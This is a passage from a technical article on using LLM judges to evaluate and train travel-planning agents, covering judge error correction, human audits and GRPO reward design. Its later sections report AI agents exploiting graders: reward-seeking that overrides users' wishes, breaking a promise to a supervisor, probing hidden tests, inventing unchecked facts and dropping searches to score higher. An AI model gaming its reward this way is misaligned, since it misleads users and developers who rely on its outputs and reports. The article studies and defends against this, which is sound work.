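A developer can test for most of these weaknesses by damaging a few dozen itinerary runs that human reviewers have passed. A script can change a date, insert a tool that doesn't exist or repeat a search five times. But not every change makes a run worse. Deleting an intermediate step, one of KC's nine changes, might only remove a flight search that the itinerary never used.

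### Why some tasks are easier to judge

Some judges agree with people almost completely. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks that leave out details the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human labels on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the whole task succeeded (kappa 0.94). A second judge from another company gave nearly the same verdicts.

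The most likely reason is that this judge is given the correct answers. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", it receives the user's true preferences, the intended time and the number of guests, which the agent has to ask for or work out. It then reads the full run, with a screenshot of every step, and answers yes or no to narrow criteria. People had also reviewed each task twice and removed ambiguous requirements. The judge in Im's study had to decide from a transcript, without the correct answer, whether a request had been handled properly.

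On this reading, *iPrefBench* fits the earlier result from *VitaBench*, where the judge's agreement with people was close to chance until it was given written criteria. Travel developers can copy this approach by having people write down the deadline, the budget and what "near the river" means to the traveller for each test request, so that the judge can check against those values. Nobody has this list in live use, so the judge will probably be more accurate on the test set than on real requests.

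Only one person labelled each of the 100 runs, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Even if every label is right, 97% agreement on 100 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99%.

*WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, used three judges, and each produced the same ranking of agents as the human labels. The judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, and all were slightly more lenient than people, but leniency doesn't change a ranking if it is equal for every agent. The judges also decide only two of the benchmark's seven checks, with code deciding the rest, which limits the effect of their errors.

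### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer knows a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true share of good itineraries from the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes consist of good itineraries that it rightly passes and faulty ones that it wrongly passes:

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ is the true share of good itineraries, s is the share of good itineraries it passes and f is the share of faulty ones it passes. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

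θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good itineraries and 20% of faulty ones, and passes 60% overall. The share that are actually good is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%, which is close to the judge's pass rate because the good itineraries it fails and the faulty ones it passes nearly cancel out.

The correction divides by the difference between s and f, so it only works if the judge can tell good from bad. For Im's small judge, s is about 0.97 and f about 0.92, so a change of one point in the reported pass rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points.

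### When error rates don't carry over

If a second agent also gets a pass rate of 60%, but the judge passes 35% of its faulty itineraries instead of 20%, its true pass rate is (0.60 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or 45%. A developer who reused the first agent's error rates would report 57% for both agents and miss the 12-point gap between them.

This can happen even if the judge treats both agents the same way, because the agents may make different kinds of mistakes. For example, a judge that reads only the itinerary might pass 10% of plans with a visible fault, such as a late arrival, but 60% of plans with a hidden one, such as a wrong price. If 80% of the first agent's faulty plans have visible faults, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 of them, which is 20%. If the second agent's faulty plans are split evenly between visible and hidden faults, the judge passes 35% of them.

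Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out the size of the resulting error. If the judge passes the same share of good runs for both agents, it is:

error = (1 − θ) × (f of the new agent − f of the old agent) / (s − f of the old agent)

For the second agent this is 0.545 × 0.15 / 0.70, or 12 points. Two agents swap places in the ranking if the difference between their errors is larger than the true gap between them. A third agent with a true rate of 50% and no such error would rank below the second agent, even though it is better.

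In a simulation with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the correct ranking in 250 attempts. The researchers also cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of Lù and colleagues' data. In that analysis, three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Such judges would underrate an agent that takes more steps to succeed. KC describes the opposite bias, a preference for long runs, so a developer should test for both.

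Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run takes a lot of labels. In one study, simulated runs were divided into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs to be scored belonged to a kind with enough labels. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points.

They recommend a random audit instead. The developer picks some of each agent's runs at random, with known probabilities, and has people label them. In the simplest version, the correction is:

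true rate ≈ judge's pass rate − (faulty runs passed − good runs rejected) / runs audited

Suppose the second agent has produced 1,000 itineraries and people label 120 of them. They would find about 23 faulty itineraries that the judge passed and 5 good ones that it rejected, a difference of 18. The developer subtracts 18/120 from the judge's pass rate of 0.60 and gets an estimate of 45%, without assuming anything about the judge's error rates. Ameur and colleagues use a more refined version that predicts each label from the judge's verdict and the features of the run. In their simulations, auditing 12% of runs kept the average error at about two points.

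A more accurate judge saves more labels. With 120 labels, the 95% interval around the 45% estimate is roughly 8 points either way. Without the judge, counting the good itineraries among the 120 would give about 9 points. If the judge were wrong on 5% of runs instead of 24%, the interval would shrink to about 5 points.

The developer should also fix the number of labels in advance. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping when it looks convincing makes the interval unreliable. In the simulations, such intervals contained the true rate at every check only 53.5% of the time. The paper offers a wider interval that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

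The error formula is derived mathematically, but the evidence for the audit comes from partly synthetic data. Nobody has yet run the method on real agents with live judges, or carried out a planned experiment on whether length itself causes errors. The audit also assumes that human labels are correct. How much a developer needs the audit depends on the judge. The most accurate judge in Wang, Gu and colleagues' study ranked agents almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.97.

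### How many labels are enough

For a developer who wants to know the error rates themselves, the number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a share p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the judge passes about 20% of faulty itineraries and the developer wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.0025, or 246 faulty itineraries. If 43% of the agent's itineraries are faulty, people have to label about 570 to find that many. In the earlier example, the corrected pass rate would then lie between 54% and 60%, ignoring uncertainty in the other figures. A margin of 10 points reduces the labeling to about 145 itineraries but widens the range to 50–63%.

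The itineraries should come from different requests, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes when given the same request again. Im's interval calculations account for this. With 120 labelled conversations, the small judge's agreement with people could have been anywhere from 48% to 69%.

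## Training an agent on the verdicts

In an evaluation, a judge that wrongly passes some itineraries only distorts the score. If a developer uses the same verdicts as the reward in training, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a pass, including faults the judge missed. Random errors mostly slow learning, because good runs still earn more on average. Systematic errors are worse. If a judge never questions claims like the ten-minute walk in fault D, the agent can learn to add such a claim to every plan. The judge's error rates from before training then no longer apply, because the agent now makes different mistakes.

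### How a group of runs becomes a training signal

A common training method for tool-using agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same request. At LinkedIn, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, used it to train agents on TravelPlanner with eight runs per request. Each run gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

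Training makes everything the agent wrote in a run more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a judge gives each run a 0 or a 1, and two of eight Wuhan runs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each passing run gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failing run gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the request. The same happens if all eight pass. How often this occurs depends on the agent's pass rate:

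| Chance that a run passes | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |

Wrong passes do the most damage when the agent is weak. If all eight runs are faulty and the judge passes one, that run gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The judge in the previous section's examples passes 90% of good itineraries and 20% of faulty ones, so when only 10% of the itineraries are good, two-thirds of the runs it rewards are faulty.

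### Partial credit for the whole plan

One remedy for groups that teach nothing is to reward plans that are partly right. Zhu and colleagues did this entirely with code:

r = F × (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

F is 1 if the plan has the right format and 0 otherwise. The plan meets a share c of the commonsense constraints and a share h of the hard ones. C is 1 only if the plan meets every commonsense constraint, H is 1 only if it meets every hard constraint, and P is 1 only if it meets them all. The researchers compared a dense reward, with all five weights set to 1, a category reward that uses only C, H and P, and a sparse reward that uses only P. A correctly formatted plan that breaks one of the eight commonsense constraints and meets every hard one gets 0.875 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 out of 5 under the dense reward, 1 out of 3 under the category reward and 0 under the sparse reward.

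The table shows how many test requests the agents fully solved after 500 training steps, averaged over five training runs. In the last row, the rewards change from dense to sparse during training.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter agent | 32-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0% | 44.3% |
| Dense, then category, then sparse | 27.1% | 47.0% |

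Before training, the small model produced no valid plans on the test set, so a sparse reward had nothing to reinforce, and all five of those training runs collapsed. The large model started at 0.6%. If its rate on the training requests was similar, about one group in twenty contained a success at first, which was enough for it to learn from the sparse reward. The differences between the large model's results under each reward are within the range of chance. With longer training on the dense reward, the small model peaked at 56.4% and the large one at 56.9%, so partial credit matters most for developers who want to train a small agent.

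As Zhu and colleagues point out, the best possible plan is the same under all of these rewards. But an agent that can't find it may settle on a plan that earns most of the partial credit and still misses the meeting.

The same approach works with an LLM judge that checks a rubric. At Alibaba, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE-RL*, trained agents for research and travel planning with this reward:

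r = α × (share of criteria met) + (1 − α) × (1 if all are met, otherwise 0)

If α is 0.5, a Wuhan run that meets all four criteria gets 1, one that meets three gets 0.375, and one that meets two gets 0.25. Suppose all eight runs fail, but half meet three criteria and half meet two. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the agent can now learn from a request it never solved. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The advantages would also be +1 and −1 if the runs were equally good and the judge had misread a price in half of them.

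Zhang and colleagues also adjust the difficulty of the requests. A second model writes each request and its rubric, and its reward is highest when about half of the agent's runs succeed. It gets no reward if it writes criteria that depend on tool output without first looking at real output. After training, a 9-billion-parameter agent passed 45.6% of multi-day itinerary tasks, up from 32.1%, on a benchmark with rubrics calibrated by experts. The agent also learns from its own better runs, so the gain can't be attributed to partial credit alone.

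### Rewards for individual turns

A judge can check each turn without giving each turn its own reward. DiDi's verifier, for example, checks every tool turn but multiplies the verdicts into a single score for the run. If the agent misstates the hotel price it found in turn 3, GRPO also discourages its correct train search in turn 1. With a separate reward for each turn, the train search could still earn credit.

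*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares rewarding the whole trajectory with rewarding individual turns. In the first experiment, an agent searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. When rewarded only for the final answer, the agent ended up getting no answers right. Adding rewards for the search to the final reward raised accuracy to 33%, and giving them separately at the search turn raised it to 50%.

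But giving GRPO a separate reward at each turn requires a new group of runs at each turn. With eight alternatives per turn, the four searches and final itinerary in the Wuhan example would need 8⁴, or 4,096, runs for one request. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which avoids the extra runs by training a second model to predict future reward. An LLM judge scored each turn, and code checked the final answer. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 44.7%, compared with 43.2% for a final reward alone and 42.9% for a merged reward. The accuracy gain was small, but training was also more stable.

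The same study comes closest to measuring how a tool-using agent exploits an LLM judge. In one variant, the researchers treated each turn as an independent training example. Agents trained this way often earned high turn rewards but gave poor final answers, and their accuracy was only 29.3% when each turn had its own reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that the agents over-optimised the turn rewards. This is limited evidence because the same variant reached only 33.5% without turn rewards, so splitting the run into separate examples explains most of the drop. The turns may also have deserved their high scores, since a sensible search doesn't guarantee a right answer. Nobody seems to have published a clear measurement of a travel itinerary agent exploiting its judge.

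One safeguard is to reward good intermediate work only if the result is also good. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for planning its tool calls well and following the plan. Because the agent could earn this reward by writing itself an easy plan, the researchers multiply the reward by the score for the final answer. They also normalise the rewards for single steps, phases and whole runs separately before combining them, so that none dominates. A travel developer could similarly count the turn rewards only when the itinerary passes the gate. The drawback is that the agent gets no turn rewards on requests where every run fails, which is where it most needs them.

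A final reward can also teach an agent to make worse tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that solve maths problems by running code. During training, the share of calls that ran successfully fell, though the agents used the tool about as often. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped below that of a model without tools.

To see why, suppose four of eight runs pass and all have the same number of turns, so each passing run has an advantage of +1 and each failing run −1. Each passing run contains 100 tokens of tool calls and each failing run 160, perhaps because the agent retried after errors. The total credit for tool calls is 400 − 640 = −240, so on balance training discourages them, including calls that worked in failing runs. The study's main correction adds the same amount to every tool-call token's credit, just enough that the total is no longer negative.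 Here the amount is 240/1,040, or 0.23, so tool-call tokens in passing runs get +1.23 and those in failing runs get −0.77.

The full method also compares runs with and without tools and retrains the model on calls from earlier successful runs. It raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Nobody has tested it on travel, where the comparison with tool-free runs would rarely apply because almost every trip needs a search.

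### Whether better judges make better rewards

Wang, Gu and colleagues, whose 931 phone runs and six judging methods are described in the previous section, also trained an agent on judges' verdicts. They used GRPO with eight runs per task and changed only the source of the reward. In the table, accuracy means agreement with human labels. Success in the final tests was determined by the benchmark's coded rules.

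| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Success rate after last step, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the coded rules had an advantage because the same rules were used to score the final results. The judges provide only three data points, all from the same judging method. The reported computing time implies a single training run per reward source, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

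GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but 93.7% of GPT-5.2's passes were correct, compared with 80.2% of Qwen's. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did better at its best checkpoint, which may mean wrong passes do more harm in training than wrong rejections. But by the last step, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks.

GRPO also limits how strict a judge should be. Suppose 10% of an agent's itineraries are good, and a strict judge passes 60% of good ones and 2% of faulty ones. About 77% of its passes are correct, against 33% for the lenient judge described earlier. But it passes so few runs that 52% of groups contain no pass, against 8% for the lenient judge. To make a strict judge more practical, a developer could start with easier requests or add partial credit from coded checks.

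### Learning to please the grader

An agent may exploit a judge just because certain phrases earned passes. Training might also produce a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which can be a narrow habit such as always skipping difficult tests.

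Reward-seeking is hard to measure because the grader usually rewards the behaviour users prefer. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies tend to write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents had to describe users' preferences as well as the grader's, because otherwise the model might infer that they were the same.

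The team applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' choices favored the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the others.

The researchers then made honesty conflict with finishing the task by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed.

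| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also gave larger gaps for models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

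These results are good evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, but they come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The study didn't test travel agents, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

A travel agent faces a similar choice, however. In the Wuhan run, it could either admit that it hadn't checked the walking distance to the river or make up a figure. If the judge fails incomplete plans and can't detect invented facts, making up the figure scores higher. The developer can change this by scoring an honest "distance not confirmed" above an unsupported claim.

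Agents can exploit coded checks too. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR, in which the model built its submissions to reveal details of hidden tests. A simpler exploit might be enough for a travel agent. If a budget rule allows plans to cost 1.5 times the stated limit, as *VeriTrip*'s does, an agent trained on it could learn to exceed the limit by half.

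### Signs of trouble in a travel agent

Several changes during training should prompt a developer to read some itineraries:

| Change | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer searches per trip | Each search gives the judge another chance to fail the run | Whether guesses have replaced search results |
| Shorter itineraries | Fewer claims mean fewer errors to find | Whether the plan leaves out anything the traveller asked for |
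| As many searches, but more of them fail | The final reward discourages calls that worked | The share of calls that return a usable result |
| More phrases such as "arrives in good time" | The judge gives credit for confident wording | Whether the verdict changes when someone deletes them |
| The judge's scores rise but people's don't | The agent is exploiting the judge | Itineraries that the judge passes and people reject |

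DiDi's reward rule could cause the first of these without deliberate deception. Each turn adds another chance of a false alarm, so a good trip with four searches is more likely to pass than one with seven. The agent can therefore get a higher reward by dropping three searches, even if they would have found a better hotel. The rule also does not penalize an invented claim that belongs to no turn. Tracing every claim to its source would remove the reward for guessing, and having a second judge confirm failures would reduce the penalty for searching.

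None of these signs proves that something is wrong, so the developer has to compare the actual itineraries. A trained agent may search less because it has stopped repeating searches, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did after early runs full of duplicate calls.

### Keeping the evaluation separate

The judge that supplies the reward can't show whether the agent has learned to exploit it. The developer needs a second judge for evaluation, preferably a different model with a different prompt and access to every tool response. The second judge's verdicts must stay out of the reward, and they should not be the only basis for choosing a checkpoint, because picking the highest of many scores favours checkpoints that benefit from that judge's mistakes. Pass rates can vary a lot between checkpoints. In one of Zhu and colleagues' training runs, the pass rate fell from 44% to 26% and then rose to 51%.

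Code should supply as much of the reward as it can. Qu and colleagues went furthest by training on rules alone. A developer who keeps the judge can multiply its score by a coded gate for dates, prices and arrival times, so that persuasive writing can't make up for a missed meeting. It helps to reserve some coded checks for evaluation. If the agent improves only on the checks it trained on, it has probably learned to pass them rather than to plan.

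People also need to label new itineraries from each checkpoint that the developer might release. The most useful itineraries for detecting exploitation are those that the training judge passed. Suppose people label 60 of these before training and find 3 faulty ones, then label 60 from the trained agent and find 12. The share of wrong passes has risen from 5% to 20%, a larger change than chance would usually produce. The developer can then add the newly discovered faults to the judge's rubric or to the coded checks, and test the changed judge on held-out runs before resuming training.
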